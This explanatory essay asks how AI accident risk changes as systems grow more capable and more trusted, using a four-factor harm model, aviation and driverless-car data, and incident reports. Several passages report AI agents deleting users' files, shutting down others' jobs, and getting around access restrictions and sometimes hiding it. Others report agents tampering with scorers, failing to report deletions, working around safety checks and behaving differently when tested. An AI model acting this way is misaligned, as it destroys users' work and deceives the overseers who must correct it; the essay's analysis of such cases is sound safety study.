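# AI accidents and capability: why the risk can fall as systems improve and rise again as they are trusted

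## What an AI accident is and how its risk is estimated

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes through error or misjudgment, when neither the developer nor the user wanted the harm and the system had no hostile aim. AI safety researchers distinguish accidents from other AI risks, such as people deliberately misusing AI or systems pursuing aims nobody gave them. They disagree about what happens to accident risk as systems improve. A more competent system makes fewer errors, which should mean fewer accidents. But people may also give it more work, with more at stake and less checking, and each of those changes increases the risk.

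An ordinary case involves William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had Claude, the AI model made by the company Anthropic, renumber some pages. Claude deleted Baude's entire current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. The file-syncing service Dropbox still had copies, so the files came back, and Baude told the story publicly as a warning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, published in November 2026. (The headline has "rogue" in it, but nothing in the story points to any aim beyond renumbering pages.)

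Small changes to the facts would turn this into a different kind of risk. If someone with a grudge had got into Baude's account and told Claude to destroy the notes, that would be misuse. If Claude had deleted the notes to hide an earlier mistake, that would be misalignment, because it would have been pursuing an aim that neither Baude nor Anthropic had given it. If law schools all felt obliged to hand their course files to AI agents because other schools were doing it, and lost notes became routine, researchers would call that structural risk, because correcting one professor or one model would change very little.

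### How researchers divide up AI risk

In 2019 most writers on AI policy used only two of these headings, accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for adding a third, structure. They define accident risk as harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". The standard example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse covers unethical use by people, most clearly when the motive is malicious. Taking the structural perspective means asking how a technology changes the incentives and the environment that everyone acts in, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

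Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by the remedy each brings to mind. Someone thinking about misuse wants to change a bad actor's motives or access, while someone thinking about accidents wants a more careful or more competent engineer. The structural view starts from situations in which the risk would stay about the same even if any one person behaved better.

One event can fall under several headings. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. The death was an accident in the sense that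 nobody wanted it, but better perception would not have prevented it.

The 2019 scheme has no separate category for systems that knowingly cause harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), includes one among its four categories: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. In a mistake, a short run of outputs causes harm without the system knowing that it would. In one example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Another is the AI product that took a sarcastic remark at face value and advised people to put glue on pizza to keep the cheese on. The paper warns that the categories overlap and that many real cases will be mixtures.

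Shah and colleagues give the word "know" a technical meaning here. They ask whether the reason for the harm was *intrinsic*, meaning that the system could in principle have predicted it. An intrinsic reason must be present somewhere in the system or its training. The model need not be able to put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations) to detect it. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the system's surroundings. For example, if an AI system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told it about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the joke is a mistake.

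That test is hard to apply to actual accidents. In September 2026 SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* described an agent working on software that analyses stock-options data. While rebuilding a testing environment, the agent found junctions, which are Windows pointers to files stored elsewhere. It treated them as real folders, followed them to the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files. Whether this was an error under the DeepMind definition seems to depend on whether the model's activations contained the information that the junctions were links, though most people would simply call it one. Nobody outside a research laboratory could find out what the activations contained.

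*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) takes a coarser approach that is easier to use. It pools 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts them by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal, and whether it comes before or after deployment. Both deletions would be classified as caused by AI, unintentional and after deployment. However, 21% of the coded risks did not fit clearly under "human" or "AI", either because the earlier framework was vague about the cause or because the harm came from the two interacting. Agent accidents could reasonably be placed in this group too, since a person has to give the agent access before it can delete anything.

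### The broad and the narrow sense of "accident"

Because these schemes define their categories differently, "accident" has two meanings in the literature. In the broad sense, it covers anything an AI system does that nobody intended. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses the term this way, and its accident risks include systems that pursue goals no person would want and systems that try to deceive people in the process. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition is broad enough to include these cases. In the narrow sense, an accident is an error or a misjudgment, close to what Shah and colleagues call a mistake.

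From here on, "accident" means only harm that neither the developer nor the user intended and that does not serve a hostile aim of the system. This definition depends on aims, so harm still counts as an accident when the agent had the relevant fact somewhere in its network but failed to use it. Reckless acts, in which an agent bypasses a safeguard to finish a task its user assigned, are borderline cases between accidents and misalignment.

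The two senses are worth keeping apart because capability should affect them differently. Greater skill reduces blunders, but it does not correct an unwanted goal and can help a system pursue that goal more effectively. A single curve for "accidents" in the broad sense would add together two quantities that may well move in opposite directions.

Harm caused by negligence can still be an accident in the narrow sense. Some people disagree, including a commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's first author, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. That seems right, and it matters for AI agents because someone can nearly always point to a backup that the user should have made.

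### Four factors

The expected harm from accidents over some period is a product of four quantities:

expected harm = exposure × error rate × share of errors not caught × severity

This is an identity, so it assumes nothing about how AI systems behave. In tasks × (errors ÷ tasks) × (uncaught errors ÷ errors) × (harm ÷ uncaught errors), everything cancels except the harm. Severity has to be averaged over uncaught errors only, because they may be more harmful than the average error. The units also have to match, so an error rate per action has to be multiplied by the number of actions, which may run to hundreds in a single task. Car industry engineers already rate hazards similarly, by how severe the injury would be, how often a vehicle is in the situation, and whether a typical driver could act in time to prevent the injury.

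**Exposure** is the number of tasks or actions people give the system. It depends on how widely the system is used, and the same model can have ten users or ten million.

**Error rate** is the share of those tasks or actions in which the system goes wrong. Of the factors, it depends most on the system itself, through its capability and reliability. Capability is what a system can do at its best on a task, and reliability is how consistently and predictably it performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. An agent that can renumber pages perfectly but deletes them in one run in a thousand is capable of the task but not reliable at it. Users also affect the error rate through the tasks they choose and the information they supply or withhold. Shah and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where staff often pass on key facts by word of mouth. An AI system that sees only the digital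 records can then make a poor decision because it lacks a fact that all the nurses on the ward know.

**The share of errors not caught** depends on oversight, meaning checks by people or other systems that can stop an error before it does harm. Shah and colleagues describe "shields", which verify that an action is safe before it takes effect, and mention an AI system for cooling data centres that used one. Oversight depends mostly on how a system is used, but also on how fast it acts and what its errors look like. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported that the agent that deleted the 48,000 files, which it named as Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, took 103 seconds, so a person checking every five minutes would have been too late to stop it.

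**Severity** is how much harm an uncorrected error does. It depends heavily on a system's permissions (the tools, data and powers to act that people give it) and on what happens to be within reach. Deleting the wrong files, for example, has done very different amounts of harm. Baude lost nothing permanently, thanks to Dropbox. In the 48,000-file case, the agent also wrecked the Git repository that stored the project's past versions, leaving the file history unrecoverable, and developers on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. The difference in harm came from permissions, supervision and backups, all of which people had settled before the agent did anything.

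So three of the factors depend wholly or mainly on how the system is used, and the fourth depends mainly on the system itself. Shah and colleagues draw a similar distinction by comparing misalignment with mistakes. They hold that examining a model is enough, in principle, to assess misalignment on given inputs, but that assessing mistakes also requires examining the deployment.

These cases can't be used to estimate the error rate. Newspapers report the agent that wiped a directory but not the enormous number that didn't, so the total number of tasks is missing. Uncaught errors are also hard to count, since some go unnoticed for a long time. An expected value also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A thousand lost afternoons and one disaster can have the same expected harm, although most people would much prefer the lost afternoons.

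### The shapes that risk can take

Because the four factors multiply, small percentage changes in them roughly add up. If the error rate falls slightly as capability grows, expected harm falls when that percentage drop is larger than the combined percentage growth of the other three factors, and rises when it is smaller. If the error rate halves and the number of tasks doubles, with checking and stakes unchanged, expected harm stays the same.

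If errors always shrink faster than use expands, total harm falls steadily as systems improve. This would happen if people kept using better systems for the same jobs, with the same checks. If use always expands faster, total harm rises with every improvement, even though each individual task gets safer.

The other two shapes are non-monotone, meaning that they change direction. Risk may fall and then rise. Early on, people give a system only small jobs and read what it produces, so risk falls as improvement removes errors. Once errors are rare, people stop reading the output and start delegating, which means giving a system more work, higher stakes or wider permissions, with less oversight. Risk then rises because the few remaining errors can do serious damage.

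Risk may also rise and then fall, because a very poor system does no harm if nobody deploys it. Guest and colleagues describe such a case, which they call the "dangerous valley" (a valley in safety, so a hump on a graph of risk). It concerns alignment, by which they mean how far a system does what its developer intended. When alignment is very low, even a selfish developer would lose by releasing the system, so it is not released. When alignment is middling, release benefits the developer, who bears only part of the possible harm, but society can expect to lose more than it gains. When alignment is high, the danger is mostly gone. The reasoning also applies fairly well to capability, since developers have little reason to release a system that is too incompetent to be useful.

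A capability limit is a level of capability above which systems are not to be built or deployed. Proposing one to protect against accidents assumes that risk is higher above the limit than at it. If risk rises steadily with capability, this is true wherever the limit is set, and a lower limit is safer. If risk falls steadily, the assumption is always false, and a limit keeps risk higher than it would be with better systems. If risk falls and then rises, the limit has to be near the point where risk is lowest, so someone has to know roughly where that point is. If risk rises and then falls, a limit set before the peak avoids the highest risk, but a limit set at the peak keeps risk there.

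The assumption is easier to make for misuse. Shah and colleagues set capability thresholds at which misuse could occur, and below them they can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to help an attacker do severe harm. This argument does not work for accidents, because a lack of ability is one of their causes.

A limit also requires a single curve relating risk to capability. Such a curve exists only if exposure, oversight and permissions vary with capability in some regular way. Two companies can run the same model and face very different expected harm if one makes nightly backups and has a person approve every deletion, while the other runs an unsupervised agent on its production server.

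## The view that more capable systems cause fewer accidents

The simplest view of AI accidents is that they happen because systems aren't competent enough, so improving the systems will steadily reduce the risk and eventually remove it. The agent that deleted William Baude's syllabus, for example, wasn't capable enough to renumber some pages and stop there.

A more capable system can avoid some accidents because it is more likely to work out what its user meant, including what the user never thought to mention, and to foresee side effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview describes an early version that caused such side effects. A researcher asked it to stop one evaluation job that was no longer useful, and it took down all similar jobs on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. A system that had checked whose jobs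 they were could have stopped only the one the researcher meant.

A better system can also notice its own mistakes. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 was much less likely than any of its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported. An agent that notices it has deleted the wrong folder may be able to restore it before anyone needs it.

A more capable system may make fewer errors and also repair more of them, and because these gains multiply, accidents can fall faster than errors do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes an error in 4% of tasks and repairs half of those errors itself, so 2% of tasks end badly. Its successor makes an error in 2% of tasks and repairs three-quarters of them, so 0.5% end badly. The share of tasks that end badly has fallen by three-quarters, although the error rate has only halved.

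### Destructive actions by Claude models

Anthropic's system card, published in April 2026, includes a fairly direct test. An AI model has to finish a task it is partway through. The task is hard to complete without side effects, time is short, and nobody is available to give guidance, which puts some pressure on the model to take destructive actions that nobody authorised. A second AI model simulates the computer by generating the result of each command, so no real system can be damaged.

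A model can fail this test by taking a destructive action, such as disrupting other users, or by being "ineffective". An ineffective model refuses before establishing that there is a real obstacle, or gives up without looking for a safe alternative. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time and was ineffective another 0.5% of the time.

Anthropic gives the older models' results only as bars in a chart. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of online notes on the system card, puts total failures at 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. These totals include runs in which a model gave up too soon, as well as destructive actions. The notes don't split the older totals, so the fall in destructive actions alone could be larger or smaller.

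The result is more convincing because it counts both kinds of failure. A model can avoid all destruction by doing nothing, so an overly cautious model would do well on the first measure but badly on the second. Mythos Preview had the lowest failure rate of any tested model on both, which seems to reflect skill more than caution.

In a second test, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. Researchers cut off each record just before the destructive action and had both models choose the next step. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Mythos Preview chose a destructive step in 18–25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. Anthropic warns that the size of the gap depends heavily on which model's sessions the test starts from. Both models chose a destructive step less than half the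 time, even though every record came from a session in which one of them had done so at that point. Many of these errors therefore seem to happen on only some runs.

It is harder to show that greater ability caused the improvement, because newer models also differ from older ones in their training. Anthropic credits its better safety results both to changes in training and to the more powerful model's "increased capacity for discernment". The early versions of Mythos Preview came before some of the most effective training changes and were still less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, which is some evidence that ability helped. But those early versions also caused all of the most severe incidents that Anthropic saw, including the one with the evaluation jobs. The final version behaved much better, presumably with similar ability, so training mattered a good deal too.

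Not every new model has improved on the one before. Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7. However, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did slightly worse on alignment tests than the earlier Mythos Preview and still sometimes acted destructively to reach a user's goal. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive while taking them, so a better understanding of instructions would not prevent them.

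Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Mythos Preview commented on being evaluated about 30% more often than Opus 4.6 did, although Anthropic thinks this is mostly because the model refuses more often and phrases its refusals differently.

### Cheating rates across developers

Anthropic's numbers cover only its own models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, compares models from different companies in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The tracker includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

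Cheating here means tampering with the task's scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one scenario, someone asks an agent to free up space in a shared store of software builds. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. That is close to an accident, but an agent that tampers with its scorer has not made a mistake.

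An agent that tries honestly and gets everything wrong has a cheating rate of zero, however much it breaks, so a cheating rate is not an error rate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a similar definition in its tests. It counts a model as cheating when the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit, so a mistake within the rules would not count. UK AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds because its automated cheating monitor can miss cases. Cheating rates are still relevant to accidents, since an agent that takes forbidden shortcuts will sometimes damage things its user wanted to keep.

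Within a single company's models, the newer ones tend to cheat less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though the confidence interval for the second figure runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 models scored between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. (Flash is Google's line of smaller, faster models, so that comparison mixes size with age.)

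Comparisons between companies fit the view less well. Gray Swan dates GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon one day apart, but their cheating rates are 0.8% and 8.0% respectively. A tenfold gap between two such recent models is hard to explain by capability alone, and differences in how the companies train them seem a likelier cause.

### Airliners

It is hard to check whether more capable AI agents cause fewer accidents in everyday use, because nobody publishes how many tasks agents carry out or how much harm results. Airlines, by contrast, have counted flights and crashes for decades.

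In 1959, at the start of the jet age, commercial jets had more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures, according to Boeing data that the Flight Safety Foundation cites. By 1969 the rate was below five. Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026) quotes the head of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, as saying that there was one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. For 2025 alone, IATA (2026) counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights, or about 0.2 per million. The Boeing and IATA figures cover different sets of aircraft, but the fall since 1959 is more than a hundredfold.

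The fatal accident rate fell by 37.5%, from one in 3.5 million flights to one in 5.6 million. A 60% increase in flights would have kept the number of fatal accidents the same. Over the long run, traffic has not grown fast enough to offset the falling rate. Airbus' *Fatal Accidents* reports that the total number of accidents has kept falling each decade, despite significant growth in traffic.

Single years are much less informative. Between 2024 and 2025, IATA's count of all accidents fell from 54 to 51 while flights increased, but fatal accidents rose from seven to eight and deaths on board from 244 to 394. The direction can also depend on who is counting. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, recorded a drop in fatal accidents from ten to four over the same two years, according to Human Progress' *global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in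 2025*.

Aviation shows that errors can fall faster than use grows, and keep doing so for more than sixty years. It is weaker evidence that better machines are enough. Airbus calls new technology in each generation of aircraft a key contributor, but the Flight Safety Foundation also gives a critical role to industry-wide efforts, such as global plans to stop aircraft running off runways. The job has also stayed much the same. Airliners still carry passengers between airports while air traffic controllers follow them, and airlines have kept two pilots on board even as aircraft have become safer.

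### Driverless cars

Driverless taxis are a closer comparison with unsupervised AI agents because nobody is at the wheel. At Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, remote staff can still advise a car that gets stuck. Waymo researchers compared the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same areas, using 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 (Kusano et al., 2025). They found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo's figures up to June 2025, covering 96 million miles, show a 91% reduction in serious crashes.

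Those numbers are good evidence about serious injuries, but they can't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because deaths are so much rarer. Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, worked out the distances needed in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without a death is

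P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, the chance of driving m miles without a death must be 5% or less when r is the human death rate per mile. That requires rm to be about 3, so the fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

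The distance needed rises from 275 million miles with no deaths to about 435 million with one. Even a fleet with a death rate 85% below the human one has more than a one-in-three chance of a death within the first 275 million miles. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, still a large gain, takes about 11 billion miles. By comparison, 96 million miles is a short distance, which a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would cover without a death about a third of the time.

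Researchers therefore rely on the more common kinds of crash and assume that deaths fall along with them. This assumption is plausible for cars, where a fatal crash is often a worse version of an ordinary one, but less obviously true for AI agents, whose worst errors may not resemble their everyday ones. In either case, after a thousand test runs without a disaster, researchers can conclude only that the disaster rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, and a widely used agent may complete a thousand tasks in minutes.

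### When the work and the stakes grow

All this evidence comes from settings where the work stays roughly the same. Anthropic gave each model the same test, and a mile of city driving is much the same job for any driver. The view is directly about the error rate, which is one of the four factors that make up expected harm. It holds only if the other three stay roughly fixed, or at least grow slowly.

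More capable systems may not cause fewer accidents. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a seasoned mountaineering guide, whose skill leads clients onto more dangerous climbs. People who expect accidents to fall can accept this but argue that errors may shrink faster than the stakes grow, as they have in aviation. Failures on Anthropic's test fell about 31-fold within half a year, from 25.0% to 0.8%. If errors in real use fell as much, the other three factors would together have to grow 31-fold before expected harm returned to its old level.

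That is a wide margin, but a company could use it up quickly. Giving an agent ten times as many tasks, with three times as much at stake in each, would use nearly all of it. The test also put models in situations designed to induce errors, so its failure rates differ from those in ordinary use, where the improvement could be smaller.

A stronger reply is that counting only the harm done by AI can make an improvement look like a growing danger, because it leaves out the accidents people would have had doing the same work. As passengers take Waymos instead of driving, the company's cars cover more miles and will probably have more crashes, but there will be fewer crashes overall if the cars are safer than the drivers they replace. In the same way, AI accidents could increase while the total number of accidents falls, because people no longer make mistakes in the work they hand over.

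This argument holds where an AI system takes over a job that people were already doing and makes fewer or milder errors. It doesn't cover work that nobody would have done without AI. If a company sets a thousand agents to reorganise files that its staff would have left alone, the agents prevent no human mistakes, and every file they wrongly delete is an additional loss.

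## The view that accidents return when capable systems are trusted with more

A company that switches to a more reliable AI system should have fewer accidents if it uses the new system exactly as it used the old one. Some people expect users to give the new system harder jobs and watch it less closely instead, until its errors, though fewer, do more damage than the old system's did.

Anthropic made this argument about its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, in the model's system card (a safety report that a developer publishes with a new model). Anthropic described it as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also thought the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released.

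### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explains how a more careful AI system can also pose more risk by comparing it to a mountaineering guide. An experienced guide may be more careful than a novice and still put clients in greater danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and these guides have the skill to take them to the most remote and dangerous parts. In Anthropic's words, the wider scope and greater skill "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

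Anthropic gives three reasons why the same could happen with AI. A more capable model can do more harm when it acts on a bad intention or dangerously misunderstands what the user wanted. It often does complex tasks in ways that are less intuitive to an average user, so a casual check of its work reveals less. And because it usually works well, people can get more out of it by giving it more independence and more powerful tools, so they have an incentive to supervise it less.

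These reasons concern only some of the four factors that make up expected harm. Greater harm per failure means higher severity, and methods that are harder to follow increase the share of errors not caught. Looser supervision also increases that share, and the more powerful tools that come with it increase severity. The argument holds even if the model makes fewer errors than its predecessors, as Mythos Preview apparently did.

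"Alignment-related risk" is broader than accident risk because Anthropic includes unwanted drives in the model as well as misunderstandings of a request. Only the misunderstandings are accidents in the narrow sense. The comparison with a guide seems to fit accidents better than unwanted drives, because the guide presumably doesn't want the clients to fall.

### Incidents inside Anthropic

Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. Anthropic had not held such a review for any earlier model. Mythos Preview passed, but by the time its system card came out six weeks later, Anthropic had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal use.

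In one incident, an early version of a model mistakenly shut down everyone's evaluation jobs. In another, an early version prepared technical material for a staff member and then posted it publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub, which the person had not wanted. Staff can rerun evaluation jobs, though this takes more time and computing, but they can't be sure of recalling public material once strangers have had a chance to copy it. In other incidents, early versions got around restrictions on what they could access, and in rare cases they seemed to hide this, which is closer to misalignment than to error.

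Anthropic calls the actions "reckless", a word it uses loosely for cases in which the model appears to ignore common-sense or explicitly stated safety limits. It generally isn't making a claim about how the model weighed the risks. After investigating, Anthropic was fairly confident that the early versions had been trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no unrelated hidden goal. That would make most of the incidents accidents or borderline cases.

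Nearly all of them involved early versions. Anthropic changed the model's training in response, but the final version still takes reckless shortcuts in many settings where less is at stake.

Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first gave them to staff. During training it had noticed some loosely similar behaviour, in which the model gamed its score instead of doing the task properly, but it was unclear whether the model would do the same in real work. Anthropic's automated audits during training are also poor at reproducing long sessions on networked computers, which is where the incidents happened.

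A deeper problem with the tests was that a test with a fixed task can't detect a change in what people use the model for. Whenever Anthropic isolated a model's tendencies and decisions, every version of Mythos Preview came out as less risky than Claude Opus 4.6. Those results may well have been correct, since Anthropic attributes the extra risk to the model's greater abilities and the new uses they made possible.

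Anthropic urged outside organisations with access to Mythos Preview not to use it where its reckless actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Anthropic expected Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automated check can block an agent's actions, to reduce the risk substantially but not eliminate it. Anthropic's advice to these organisations is a deployment limit, a restriction on where and how people may use a system. It aims to reduce the severity of errors rather than their rate, which makes sense for a model that rarely fails but whose failures, Anthropic found, have more dramatic consequences than those of earlier models.

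### How Anthropic rates its later models

If the argument is right, one might expect risk to keep growing as Anthropic releases more capable models and people rely on them more. Anthropic's published ratings have gone up, but they are weak evidence about accidents.

In April Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June it gave selected partners a new model, Claude Mythos 5, and released the same model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. The rating stayed at "very low", although Anthropic noted that general release opened new pathways to harm. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model released at the end of June, also received "very low", but Anthropic put its risk above that of earlier Sonnet models.

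Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating to "low" in August. The increase reflected greater uncertainty after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. It kept the rating at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the November rating.

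So the one clear increase came from learning more about what models had already done. The ratings also concern catastrophic harm from misalignment, so they could stay the same even if an agent deleted many folders by mistake.

The later system cards contain better evidence about behaviour. Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions at a somewhat higher rate than Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and in early internal use it sometimes interpreted its users' permissions too broadly. Mythos 5.1, released in September, ignored explicit constraints less often than earlier models. However, when Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of responses. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. A rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 100 cases in every million responses.

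The gap in testing has also persisted. Anthropic acknowledged in September that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, had caught the recent cases. Its automated audit still had relatively thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, where people are presumably least likely to follow every step.

### Four levels of reliability

An example with invented numbers helps show when accidents return. Suppose a company has an AI system process 1,000 supplier invoices a month. At first the system only drafts accounting entries. A clerk checks them and catches 90% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $100 to fix. Once the system makes errors in only 0.1% of invoices, the company lets it send the payments itself. The clerk now catches only 20% of the errors, and each one that gets through costs $10,000.

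| Error rate | Errors per month | Share not caught | Harm per uncaught error | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10% | $100 | $500 |
| 1% | 10 | 10% | $100 | $100 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 80% | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 80% | $10,000 | $80 |

Expected monthly harm falls from $500 to $100, jumps to $8,000 and then falls to $80. The system gets more reliable at every step. The jump comes entirely from how the company uses it, because a system with a 0.1% error rate would cause only $10 of expected harm a month under the old arrangements.

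The higher stakes matter more here than the weaker checking. If the company had checked less carefully but still only let the system draft entries, expected harm at the 0.1% error rate would be $80, still below the $100 at the previous level. If it had let the system send payments but checked as carefully as before, expected harm would be $1,000, compared with $8,000 when both changed.

The general condition follows from writing the four factors as N × e × u × s (tasks, error rate, uncaught share and severity). Call the earlier level 1 and the later level 2. Harm has risen if the later product divided by the earlier one is greater than 1, which rearranges to

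(N₂ × u₂ × s₂) ÷ (N₁ × u₁ × s₁) > e₁ ÷ e₂

Risk rises when the product of exposure, the uncaught share and severity grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. When the company first lets the system send payments, the uncaught share grows 8-fold and severity 100-fold, so the product grows 800-fold. The error rate has shrunk only 10-fold, so expected harm rises 80-fold. At the final step, the company changes nothing, so the product stays the same and a 100-fold drop in the error rate cuts expected harm 100-fold.

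The condition also limits how much weaker checking alone can increase expected harm. The share of errors that go uncaught can't exceed 100%, so if a company's clerk catches 90% of errors, removing the clerk can multiply expected harm by at most ten. If the error rate has fallen more than tenfold, expected harm can return to its old level only if the company also gives the system more tasks or tasks with higher stakes. There is no obvious limit to the number of tasks or the size of the stakes.

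To let the system send payments with so little checking and keep expected harm to $100 or less, the company would need an error rate of 0.00125%, or one invoice in 80,000. It would have trouble confirming that it had reached that rate. At the lowest error rate in the table, an uncaught error occurs about once in 125 months, so the company could easily go ten years without one. Even at 0.1%, it would have a 45% chance of no loss in any given month, and a manager could mistake a month or two without a loss for proof that the system is safe.

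### The automation-risk model and Knight Capital

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, develop a more formal version of this idea. They write the expected loss from a single decision as

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, which corresponds to the error rate. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which corresponds to the share of errors not caught. E[S | H] is the average severity when harm occurs. The formula covers one decision, so accounting for exposure means multiplying by the number of decisions.

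Srivastava and Sah rate a system's level of automation from 0 to 1. They score how much authority it has to decide, how hard it is to override and how slowly people detect its failures, then take the highest of these scores because a single weak point is enough to let an error through. A company can therefore have a person approve every action and still count as highly automated if failures take days to come to light.

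If every faulty output that takes effect does harm, then P(H | F, A) is the probability that a faulty output takes effect. This is useful because a company can measure things that determine that probability, such as how quickly staff can stop the system. In one invented example, a lender processes 1,000 credit applications a month, 3% of its decisions involve a failure, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. If 85% of failures take effect, the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. Human reviewers who let only 15% take effect reduce the loss to $225,000, saving far more than their assumed cost of $100,000.

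Their real-world example is the trading firm Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, the firm began using new trading software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The software placed orders by itself, with little monitoring, and lost $440 million in 45 minutes before staff stopped it. The loss used up nearly all of the firm's capital, and another company later acquired the firm.

Srivastava and Sah put the firm's maximum exposure at about $500 million and the probability that a failure would lead to harm at 0.9. A loss of $440 million then implies a probability of failure of about 0.98. They also estimate the effect of two precautions. Better oversight, including a switch that could halt trading within five minutes, would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, assuming only 15% of failures then led to harm. Better testing would have cut it to $45 million, assuming the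 probability of failure fell to 0.1.

These figures are doubtful because the formula gives an average over all the occasions when something might go wrong, whereas $440 million is the loss on the one occasion when it did. If the firm had installed new software a hundred times without trouble, its probability of failure would have been far below 0.98. The halt switch also seems misplaced in the formula, because it would have reduced the severity of the harm without making it less likely. Knight Capital lost nearly $10 million a minute on average, so at a steady pace a halt after five minutes would have left a loss of about $49 million, roughly a ninth of the actual loss.

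The Knight Capital case shows how much damage an error can do when a system acts faster than people can respond, but it is weaker evidence that accidents return as systems improve. The fault was in ordinary software, and Srivastava and Sah give no indication that the company had relaxed its supervision because the software had become more reliable.

Their model mostly leaves that question open too, because they assume that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. They acknowledge that this assumption could be wrong in either direction. Companies may test a system more thoroughly before letting it run by itself, or a highly automated system may make so many decisions that it encounters more unusual cases. They suggest that heavy automation may have discouraged testing at Knight Capital.

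In the model, a company that wants to minimise its total costs, including losses from accidents, should automate more as failures become rarer. Its accident losses may then rise even as its total costs fall, provided the company itself bears the harm. If customers or strangers bear it, the company can save money by automating while leaving everyone else worse off.

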